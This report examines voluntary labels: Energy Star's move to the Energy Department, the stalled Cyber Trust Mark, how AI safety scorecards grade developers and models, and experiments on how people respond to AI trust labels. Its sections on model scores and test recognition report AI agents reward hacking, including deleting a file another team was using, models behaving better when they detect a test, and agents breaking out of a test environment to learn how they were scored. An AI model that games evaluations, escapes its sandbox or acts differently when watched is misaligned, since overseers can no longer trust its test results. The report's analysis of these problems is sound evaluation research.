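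The programme's defenders did not fight its transfer to the Energy Department. Kelly Mariotti, head of the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers, welcomed the move because the department already sets the compulsory minimum standards for appliances. The Green Building Council was warier and asked for more openness about how the department would run and pay for the programme. *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026) reports that supporters took some comfort from the department's record with a similar partnership, the Better Buildings Initiative. The department and the EPA finished their detailed plan on 28 August and expect to complete the transfer by July 2027.

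Energy Star had meanwhile lost many of the people who ran it, including long-serving staff who left through buyouts, early retirement and layoffs. The EPA's workforce fell from 16,155 to 12,448 in the first half of 2025, and the new lead agency had lost about 11 per cent of its own. In their April 2026 letter, ASHRAE and the other signers thanked Congress for the money and acknowledged that Energy Star had lost a "significant amount of staff, institutional knowledge and contracted capacity". Ben Evans, the Green Building Council's legislative director, said the losses had slowed the certification of new products.

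The laboratories' testing was less at risk because manufacturers pay for it. The government sets the standards, and that work has clearly suffered. By the agencies' own account, the EPA had not worked on updating its requirements since early 2025. It normally reviews the requirement for a product once about half of the models sold have the seal, or about 35 per cent for long-lived appliances. Without updates, buyers will gradually learn less from the seal, as they did from the letter A in Los Angeles. Shoppers would not notice the change, since the logo looks the same whether the standard is new or ten years old.

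Energy Star's supporters had to secure its funding again for 2027. ASHRAE and its fellow signers asked for $36 million to be written into the law, as in 2026. ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins* reports that in June a House committee proposed about $33 million and kept it in the EPA's budget, even though the programme was leaving the EPA. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the last of its own bills until 16 November, well after the financial year had begun, while Congress was keeping the government open with a stopgap law.

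Energy Star still had no full-year budget in early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposal dated 8 December, would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027. It contains full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the EPA. During the previous year's fight, Building Design+Construction's *Strong bipartisan support in Congress for saving the Energy Star program* warned that a full-year stopgap would probably include no specific money for Energy Star. The danger may be smaller now, because stopgaps usually continue the terms of the previous year's law and the 2026 law contains the guaranteed minimum.

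### Why some disclosure schemes last

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, studies a range of disclosure policies, including restaurant grades and nutrition labels, and argues that most such schemes start out politically weak. The companies that have to disclose know what it costs them and are organised to resist, while the people who use the information are scattered and each gains only a little. A scheme is more likely to last if organised groups speak for its users and if some of the disclosing companies find it gives them an advantage over rivals.

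Energy Star fits this account well, but it was an easy case, since no manufacturer has to display a bad result.

Fung and his co-authors look for schemes that not only survive but also improve over time, by covering more, measuring more accurately and reaching more users. Energy Star did this for much of its history, as it grew from one kind of product to more than 70 and brought in independent testing. It has changed little since early 2025.

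In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it breaks up the old alliances around a policy and leads businesses to make investments that depend on the new rules. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, and new low-cost carriers entered the market. By then, too many companies would have lost money from a return to the old system. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but the groups that wanted tax breaks still had the same interests, and Congress gradually added new breaks.

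Energy Star's defenders had made the kind of investments Patashnik describes. Manufacturers had designed products to meet its requirements, cities had written rules around Portfolio Manager, and software companies had built services on Portfolio Manager's data. Those investments explain why abolition met so much resistance. They may also explain why the lack of new requirements has met less, since a manufacturer whose models already qualify loses nothing when the standard doesn't change and avoids paying for a redesign.

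Some of the businesses defending the seal were open about the limits of their support. ASA's *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026), from a trade association for plumbing and heating suppliers, supports Energy Star as a voluntary market signal and warns against using it for "expanded federal control". The alliance split over compulsory rules. Walton's *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* (2026) reports that in August 2026, manufacturers and energy-efficiency advocates disagreed over the Energy Department's plan to change how it sets minimum standards for appliances. Manufacturers liked the more predictable process, while advocates said it would sacrifice energy savings. But the manufacturers did not want the changes applied to standards already in final form, presumably because they had begun designing products to meet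 them.

### The Cyber Trust Mark, a label without users

The U.S. Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary seal for the security of internet-connected household devices, such as baby monitors and home cameras. The Biden administration modeled it on Energy Star and announced it in July 2023. More than three years later, it still hasn't reached the shops.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates wireless devices, adopted the programme's basic rules in March 2024. It chose the safety-testing organisation UL as lead administrator, to develop detailed standards and tests. UL withdrew in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had raised concerns about its ties to China. The commission named a replacement, the ioXt Alliance, in April 2026. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an October 2026 briefing by the law firm Wiley, describes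 months of uncertainty about whether the programme would continue.

Work on the Cyber Trust Mark has resumed. On 27 October 2026 the FCC asked for comments on how the label should look and how to police it, and put Commissioner Olivia Trusty in charge. Trusty hopes labelled products will be on sale within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). The FCC still has to settle the security requirements, the methods for testing them and the public register of approved products.

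Under the proposals, a device would carry the mark with a QR code linking to details such as how long the manufacturer will provide security updates. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reported that manufacturers would have to renew their certification every three years, and that the FCC is considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, cameras and products sold for children. The public has until 23 December to comment. Renewal matters more for these devices than for refrigerators, because a camera that was secure when sold can become easy to break into once hackers find a new flaw, while a refrigerator uses about as much electricity in its third year as in its first.

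When the programme stalled in 2025, no manufacturer had to remove a logo from its packaging and no city had to rewrite a rule. Device buyers went without whatever protection the mark might have given them, but they were unlikely to miss something they had never had. Manufacturers also had little reason to press for faster progress. The FCC says the mark will help products sell, but nobody can confirm that yet, and the agency has declined to shield companies from lawsuits if a device carrying the mark is hacked.

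The mark nevertheless survived a change of president without a body of users to defend it. But nobody had tried to abolish it the way the administration tried to abolish Energy Star, so its survival is weak evidence that a label can last without defenders.

The Cyber Trust Mark may soon get the kind of help from federal purchasing that Energy Star had in 1993. In June 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling officials to prepare rules that would require connected consumer devices sold to the federal government to carry the mark by 4 January 2027. A large guaranteed customer could persuade manufacturers to apply before shoppers know what the logo means. But the FCC was still taking comments on the label's design in late December, so the government is unlikely to find many labelled devices to buy by that date.

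## How AI companies and models are graded today

Nonprofits, universities and testing companies publish scorecards on AI developers and their models, based on public documents, questionnaires and their own experiments. A device can carry the Cyber Trust Mark only if its manufacturer applies, but an AI developer that declines to help often gets a grade anyway. AI scorecards can therefore show failures, which a seal such as Energy Star never does. Different scorecards cover a company's practices, how much it discloses, how its models behave, or whether a product is suitable for children.

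### Practices and disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on a scale from A+ to F. In the latest edition, from July 2026, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The institute is a nonprofit that also campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its biggest donor has been Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

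SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks, which set out what the companies will do as their models become more dangerous. It scores each framework on risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and it has since updated the ratings.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much AI developers disclose. Its researchers give each developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it has made public, including information about training data, computing power and how people use its models. In December 2025 the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had revised the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. A developer can earn points by reporting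 that a test went badly, so a high score does not mean its models are safe.

Developers disclose even less about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel. A Cambridge-led team examined 30 leading agents and found formal safety and evaluation documents for only four, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

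### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute first chose which companies to grade, based on a public ranking of models from 11 April 2026 and on who was still investing in the most capable systems. It included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

Its staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). The indicators range from concrete ones, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws, to broad ones, such as the quality of its strategy for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud,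 DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

On 3 June the evidence went to seven reviewers. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a youth group that lobbies for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew about, gave every company one letter grade per domain, and decided how much each indicator should count. The standards were absolute, so in principle all nine companies could have received an A.

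The institute then turned the letter grades into numbers, averaged them across reviewers to get a score for each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. If three reviewers gave a company a C (2.0), a C+ (2.3) and a B- (2.7) for governance, its governance score would be 2.33.

The domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators, so some indicators count more than others. If reviewers weighted every indicator in a domain evenly, each of the four on governance would make up about 4 per cent of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing less than 2 per cent.

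Anthropic did best overall, but the institute put OpenAI ahead on risk assessment because OpenAI ran a wider range of tests. Grades were worst for existential safety, where six companies got an F and none got more than a D+. The reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. No company had run controlled experiments on whether its flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm.

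### Six grades that depend on rounding

The index uses the American grade-point scale, on which a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7. An average usually falls between two of these values, so the issuer needs a rule for choosing the letter. The report's section on grading doesn't include one. The letters in its main table are consistent with rounding each average down to the highest grade it reaches. Rounding to the nearest grade would change some of the letters.

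| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the nine grades would change. One company would fail instead of three, and Anthropic would get a B-, so the report could no longer stress that no company scored above a C+.

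Z.ai's results show that the institute did not simply round each domain score to the nearest letter grade. The company got three F's, a C-, a D- and a D. Under nearest rounding, the highest possible scores are about 0.35 for each F (halfway to a D-), 1.85 for the C-, 0.85 for the D- and 1.15 for the D. These average 0.82, below Z.ai's overall score of 0.88. If the institute rounded down, an F could mean a score as high as 0.69, which would make the overall score possible.

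The report grades OpenAI inconsistently. Its main table gives the company's score of 2.28 a C, with an arrow marking a fall from last winter's C+, but the text beside the table gives the same score a C+. The web version from the Future of Life Institute doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because it lists values only for whole letters, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

Rounding down is defensible. The report calls the values "grade boundaries", which suggests they are minimum scores, and a strict rule suits an issuer that thinks the whole industry is doing badly. But it makes small differences of opinion look significant. Suppose four reviewers graded each domain (the real numbers are not public). If one reviewer raised OpenAI from a C to a C+ in one domain, its overall score would rise by 0.0125. Two such changes would take it past 2.3 and erase the downgrade. Restaurants that score 89 instead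 of 90 have the same problem, but the county at least publishes the cutoff.

### Scores for what models do

Artificial Analysis, a company known for ranking models by ability and speed, introduced a Safety Index for models on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals survive common ways of getting around them. A model earns credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar but harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come top. Refusing harmful requests counts for more. If it made up two-thirds of a weighted average (an invented weight), a model that refused 95 per cent of harmful requests and answered 80 per cent of harmless ones would score 90, and one that refused everything would score 67.

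The company launched the index alongside a list of risks that it drew up with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models. It started with the harms that its industry partners worried about most.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, also grades models on their answers to hazardous requests. It gives each model about 12,000 hidden prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, and compares the number of unsafe answers with that of a reference system. A model earns "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many unsafe answers as the reference system, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. "Excellent" requires fewer than one unsafe answer in a thousand, and no model achieved it at the launch in December 2024. Two Claude models were rated "Very Good", GPT-4o "Good" and Mistral Large "Fair". Newer models have since replaced all of them. MLCommons depends on funding from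 its members, including companies whose models it grades.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good result by exploiting a flaw in the task's scoring. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

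OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to the Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). Most of these tasks were mundane, but the results may still matter for dangerous ones. Cawley (2026) quotes that argument in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

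Two days after Gray Swan, the ranking company Arena published its own agent-safety table. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models worked as agents in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other AI models judged whether they had complied. On average they complied in about 15 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Rates ranged from 3.6 per cent for Inkling 2 Small, made by the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2 per cent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. In 29.5 per cent of cases a model refused only after using a tool, so a grader who read only the final answer would have missed the tool use.

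Model scores also depend heavily on the unit of measurement. MiniMax's model complied at least once in five runs with 68.3 per cent of the requests. If every run had carried the same independent chance of compliance, the figure would have been about 95 per cent, so the model must have refused some requests reliably and others hardly at all. Gray Swan gives the chance that a single attack on a model's chemical-weapons safeguards succeeds, which is 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. At those odds, there is about an even chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI instead estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attempts to break them, but that breaking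 those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews films and games for parents, rates AI products by their risk to children, with "unacceptable" as the worst rating. Its reviewers test the products, often through accounts registered to teenagers. In 2025 they rated Meta AI and the companion app Character.AI "unacceptable" and Google's versions of Gemini for children and teenagers "high risk". They rated ChatGPT a moderate risk and Claude, which is meant for adults, a minimal risk. The organisation relies on donations, grants and partnerships, including one with OpenAI that it announced in 2024. Parents could use its ratings without further explanation, unlike a technical measure such as a reward-hacking rate.

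### Where the scorecards agree and disagree

Four developers appear in most of the schemes. Higher is better in the second, third and fourth columns of the table, and lower is better in the last.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Stanford, December 2025 | Gray Swan, share of runs with cheating, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% | 46 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
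| OpenAI | C | 33% | 35 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | C | 20% | 41 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | F | 18% | 14 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic leads on practices and disclosure, while OpenAI has the lower cheating rate. The difference in cheating is less significant than it looks, because each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap.

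The AI Safety Index ranks Google's AI division third, with a C, but Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result that InternetUA reported from the cheating test. The index grades a company's policies and its work on flagship models, while Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper ones. Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan added in November, cheated about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer could not learn of this difference from the company's C.

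Good behaviour of one kind can reveal little about another, because a model can be good at recognising a request for a phishing scam and still take shortcuts when someone asks it to tidy a file store. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came second in Arena's table, complying with dangerous requests in only 8.4 per cent of runs. But InternetUA lists Moonshot's open models among the worst for cheating.

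Transparency rankings can differ from safety rankings too. DeepSeek scored 32 points in Stanford's transparency index, one more than Meta, but in July 2026 it failed the AI Safety Index while Meta got a D+. DeepSeek publishes a lot about how it builds its models but has no safety framework.

Agreement between scorecards is less meaningful when they share evidence. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for the safety-frameworks domain of its index and drew on SaferAI's research, though its own reviewers did the grading. It also used safety benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that runs a separate dashboard, so the index partly repeats that dashboard's findings. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first on safety on the dashboard and Gemini 3 Pro trailed other leading models, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

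xAI did badly under three unrelated methods, which makes the case against it stronger. Stanford's researchers looked for documents, FAR.AI attacked a model, and Gray Swan watched agents at work.

### Missing evidence and short-lived models

Most of what graders know about a company's practices comes from the company. The Future of Life Institute admits it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It could not grade companies on how well they protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

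Some secrecy is reasonable because, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains, some safety information could help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. The company has started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. Those conclusions would give graders better evidence, though readers would have to trust METR about what they cannot see.

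A low grade may therefore reflect bad practice or only a lack of disclosure. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the first five places in the index, and the four that did not took the last four. Companies with better practices to report were probably more willing to reply, and replying also counts as one of the 37 indicators. But some of the gap may exist because reviewers had nothing to read. On governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F. In effect, the panel assumed the worst about companies that disclosed little, as the unravelling argument says buyers should do with sellers who stay silent.

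Grades for AI also go out of date much faster than grades for restaurants or refrigerators. The July index used evidence only up to 3 June. FAR.AI's July results cover Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-November Gray Swan was testing their successors, and that month it published reports on three new Google models in nine days. A testing company can keep up by running the same benchmarks on every release, but a panel of professors that meets twice a year cannot. The practices the panel grades change more slowly than models, but a developer rating should probably still carry an expiry date.

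In *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI describes a platform that tracks models from 15 developers over time for risks involving cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

### Refusal scores and the views of the graders

The first version of Artificial Analysis' Safety Index covers requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons, self-harm and the abuse of children. Later versions are meant to cover deception, flattery and harmful use of tools. Starting with harmful requests is sensible, since hardly anyone disputes that a model should refuse them. But the name "Safety Index" suggests a much broader test. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in reporting its own work. A model with those faults could still get an excellent score by refusing every harmful request in the index.

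Comparisons between open and closed models also need care, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services but runs open ones locally, without the separate filters a business might add. The open-model tests are realistic for a criminal who downloads a model, but they are too harsh on a model that a bank installs behind filters.

Panels of experts can consider faults that refusal tests leave out, but they also bring their own opinions. David Krueger, one of the reviewers for the AI Safety Index, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute. He had started a well-known public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Reviewers with his views will naturally grade existential safety severely. They may be right to, but a panel of industry engineers would probably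 have given different letter grades for the same evidence.

Some of the indicators reflect positions on disputed policy questions. One measures whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute, which issues the grades, organised that statement, so companies gain credit for supporting its campaign. A new indicator covers military use of AI, and a reader who favours defence work might reverse those grades.

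The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This protects reviewers from pressure, but an outsider can't tell whether a C means that everyone thought the company was mediocre or that half the panel gave it an A and the other half an F. Publishing the spread of grades without names would solve this with little effort.

Financial conflicts of interest are a concern for the testing organisations whose work feeds into these grades. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, called the evaluations "clearly captured". He examined the conflict-of-interest rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, and objected that they overlook recent employment and pending job offers and allow donors to hold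 undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to be lenient, which no such rule can remove. These gaps could allow bias, but they are not evidence that anyone has changed a result.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a restaurant, which can't prepare for a surprise inspection, an AI model may be able to tell from its task that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In early December 2026 OpenAI reported that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a summary on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, which credits the news site The Decoder. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as one of three main reasons testing a finished model is not enough.

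In an earlier experiment, from September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained a model called o3 not to break rules covertly, and the rate at which it did so in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model misbehaved less if it believed it was in a test and more if it believed it was not. This matters for grades because part of the improvement came from the model recognising the test.

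A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can outrank a more honest one. Suppose model A breaks rules in 10 per cent of real tasks but only 1 per cent of the tasks it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. Its measured rate is 2.8 per cent (0.8 × 1 plus 0.2 × 10). Model B breaks rules in 4 per cent of tasks, whether or not anyone is testing it. A would rank first, although it misbehaves two and a half times as often in real use. If a later version of A recognised 95 per cent of tests, its measured rate would fall to about 1.5 per cent, and its grade might rise even though it treated customers the same way.

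Some tests are more vulnerable than others to models that recognize when they are being tested. A request for a nerve-agent recipe looks the same in a test as in real life, so a model that refuses whenever a request looks like a test will probably refuse many real criminals too. Tests of cheating and honeypots are more vulnerable because they measure how a model behaves when it detects no oversight. Gray Swan's low rates for OpenAI and Anthropic may mean that these companies have trained agents that are more honest, better at recognizing contrived scenarios, or both. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents models from learning the answers in training but not from recognizing a contrived scenario, such as an office with an unguarded scoring file.

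Arena took its requests from real conversations, which should make them harder to tell apart from ordinary use. An agent might still detect that its sandbox had no internet connection.

AI agents may also try to find out how they are being graded. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR later found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Apollo Research points out that this happened well before release, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside companies, where they could observe models in everyday use. Models would find it harder to distinguish this observation from normal work, and evaluators would also see versions that are never released.

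Until that is common, issuers could print beside each score the share of test runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. This would be a minimum estimate of how often the model notices, since it may notice without writing it down, but it would at least show readers which good scores to be suspicious of.

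## How people respond to safety labels on AI systems

A grade or seal for an AI system affects the market only if people believe it and choose differently because of it. Researchers have tested this mainly with imaginary products, in surveys and in one simulated market. Their labels covered privacy, accuracy or "trustworthiness" in general, so the results apply only indirectly to a label about the risk of serious harm.

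### Whether a seal raises trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). For each, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss seal for digital services, and rated the same two systems again as if both had earned it.

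After people saw the seal, their average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones. They still trusted the high-stakes systems less than they had trusted the low-stakes ones without the seal. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 points for high-stakes uses and 4.6 points for low-stakes ones. The published effect sizes range from 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations, but they measure each average gain against the variation in individual gains. Measured against the spread in people's trust before they saw the seal, the 9-point gain in trust for high-stakes uses is only about 0.3 standard deviations.

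The survey had no control group. Everyone read about the label between the two ratings, so nobody knows how much the scores would have changed without it. Participants could also guess whether the researchers expected the second rating to be higher or lower. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 francs towards the survey, although the researchers say they designed and analysed it independently.

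A year later, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) reported a different result in *In seal we trust?*, a preregistered online study. Seals generally had no effect on people's trust in AI systems, but trust increased when people trusted the institution that issued the seal.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments that dealt with the main weakness of the Swiss survey, because they randomly assigned people to see a label or not. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a simple seal for "trustworthy AI". In the second experiment, others saw a more detailed version that listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by a European Commission expert group. All the ratings used scales from 1 to 7.

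| Experiment | Participants | Label | Gain in trust in the system's competence | Gain in intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, mostly in Germany | Simple | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 232, mostly in Germany | Simple | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 232, mostly in Germany | Detailed | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 846, nearly all in the UK | Detailed | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The label raised trust in every experiment, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The same simple seal on the same imaginary system had twice as large an effect in the second experiment as in the first, for no obvious reason. Both experiments recruited people through social media and direct messages, and the average age was about 28. The third experiment gives the best estimate, because it was the largest and its participants resembled the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. In that experiment, the label raised trust in the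 system's competence by about 0.65 standard deviations and intention to use it by about 0.43. Average intention to use rose from 3.4, which indicates mild reluctance, to 4.0, the neutral midpoint of the scale.

The detailed label produced more trust than the simple one, which is mildly encouraging for issuers that want to say what they checked. This doesn't prove that people understood the seven requirements, because a longer list may look more thorough even to people who don't understand it.

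The studies disagree about whether a label matters more when the stakes are high. In the Swiss survey, the gains were larger for high-stakes uses, and 63 per cent of respondents said they would rather have a label there. Among the 66 people who chose the hiring scenario, willingness to use the AI rose from 36 to 64. But the low-stakes systems started with higher ratings, which left less room to improve, and people had picked their own scenarios. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues randomly assigned people to high-stakes systems for job and university applications or low-stakes systems that recommended music and television series. The label worked about equally well for both. This is the better test, and it does not support the idea that labels matter more when the stakes are high.

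### Why the issuer matters

These results may conflict because of who people thought was behind the seal. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told people that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. The foundation had no name or history, so nobody had a reason to dislike it. If seals work only when people find the issuer credible, as Wischnewski and colleagues found, that description could explain much of the gain.

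This explanation is plausible but untested, since de Almeida and colleagues did not vary the issuer. The finding by Wischnewski and colleagues also does not prove that a more reputable issuer would persuade sceptics, because people who trust certifiers may be more trusting in general and easier to reassure about AI, whoever signs the certificate. A better test would put the same seal on the same system and randomly vary only the issuer's name.

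When Scharowski and colleagues asked Swiss respondents who should award an AI label, 49 per cent named the government, 37 per cent a non-governmental organisation and 5 per cent a company. In separate interviews with 12 people, interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the businesses they certify. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), another interview study, found that credibility strongly influenced whether people trusted AI labels. But its interviewees were divided between certification by the company itself and by an outsider.

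Today's AI scorecards would have trouble satisfying the Swiss respondents, because industry funds MLCommons and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Readers who oppose those limits may dismiss the institute's grades, much as Florida voters ignored school grades they did not trust. A government might be the best issuer in Switzerland but a worse one in a country where half the voters distrust whoever is in power.

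More trust is not always an improvement, since the label raised trust in these experiments even though the AI systems did not exist and nobody had audited them. A lenient issuer's label would presumably raise trust as much as a strict one's until something went wrong. Some of the Swiss interviewees warned of "blind trust" in a system whose label gave no accuracy figures. People might also be more disappointed by mistakes from a certified system than from an uncertified one, because they had expected more of it. The surveys could not measure this because respondents did not use the systems they rated.

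People can also misread what a seal covers. The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria in four groups: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Eleven of the 12 interviewees said that the security criteria matched what they had in mind, but only two said so about fair user interaction. Although 81 per cent of survey respondents preferred a system with the label, only 55 per cent thought that it addressed their concerns about AI. Wischnewski and colleagues found a similar gap. People most wanted verification of the AI system, but the seals for it were the ones they understood least.

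If a seal makes customers more willing to use an AI company's products, the company has a commercial reason to want one, just as refrigerator makers wanted Energy Star. Such companies might later defend the scheme. But these experiments suggest that the seal could keep attracting customers after the inspections behind it had weakened, so the companies may have no commercial reason to defend strict inspections.

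### What people assume about products without a label

A label with several levels can show a poor result, whereas buyers cannot tell what a missing seal means. The psychologist Christina Pfeuffer ran two experiments on how people respond to such multi-level labels.

In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), 102 people rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. They rated each kind of product first with no further information, then with labels that gave its data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high, either as a graphic or in words. Trust rose with each level and anxiety fell. Labels in words produced more trust than graphics, but people would pay a larger premium for a better rating when it was shown as a graphic.

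Pfeuffer reports these results as Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data support an effect over no effect. The data overwhelmingly support an effect of the label's level on trust, but a Bayes factor does not give its size, so the results are hard to compare with those of the other studies.

The most useful finding is that, on average, people trusted products with no label about as much as products labeled with the intermediate rating. However, they rated their trust in the unlabeled products before they saw any labels, and someone who knows nothing about a product may just pick the middle of the scale.

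Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, removed most of that doubt with a second experiment on 100 people in Germany and Austria. This time the label was a traffic light for overall trustworthiness, and labelled and unlabelled products were mixed in random order. People had just been told what red, yellow and green meant, and could see that some products had no light. They still rated those products about the same as the yellow ones for trust, acceptance and intention to use. Average trust in the unlabelled products was about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little below the midpoint, so people weren't simply choosing the middle of the scale.

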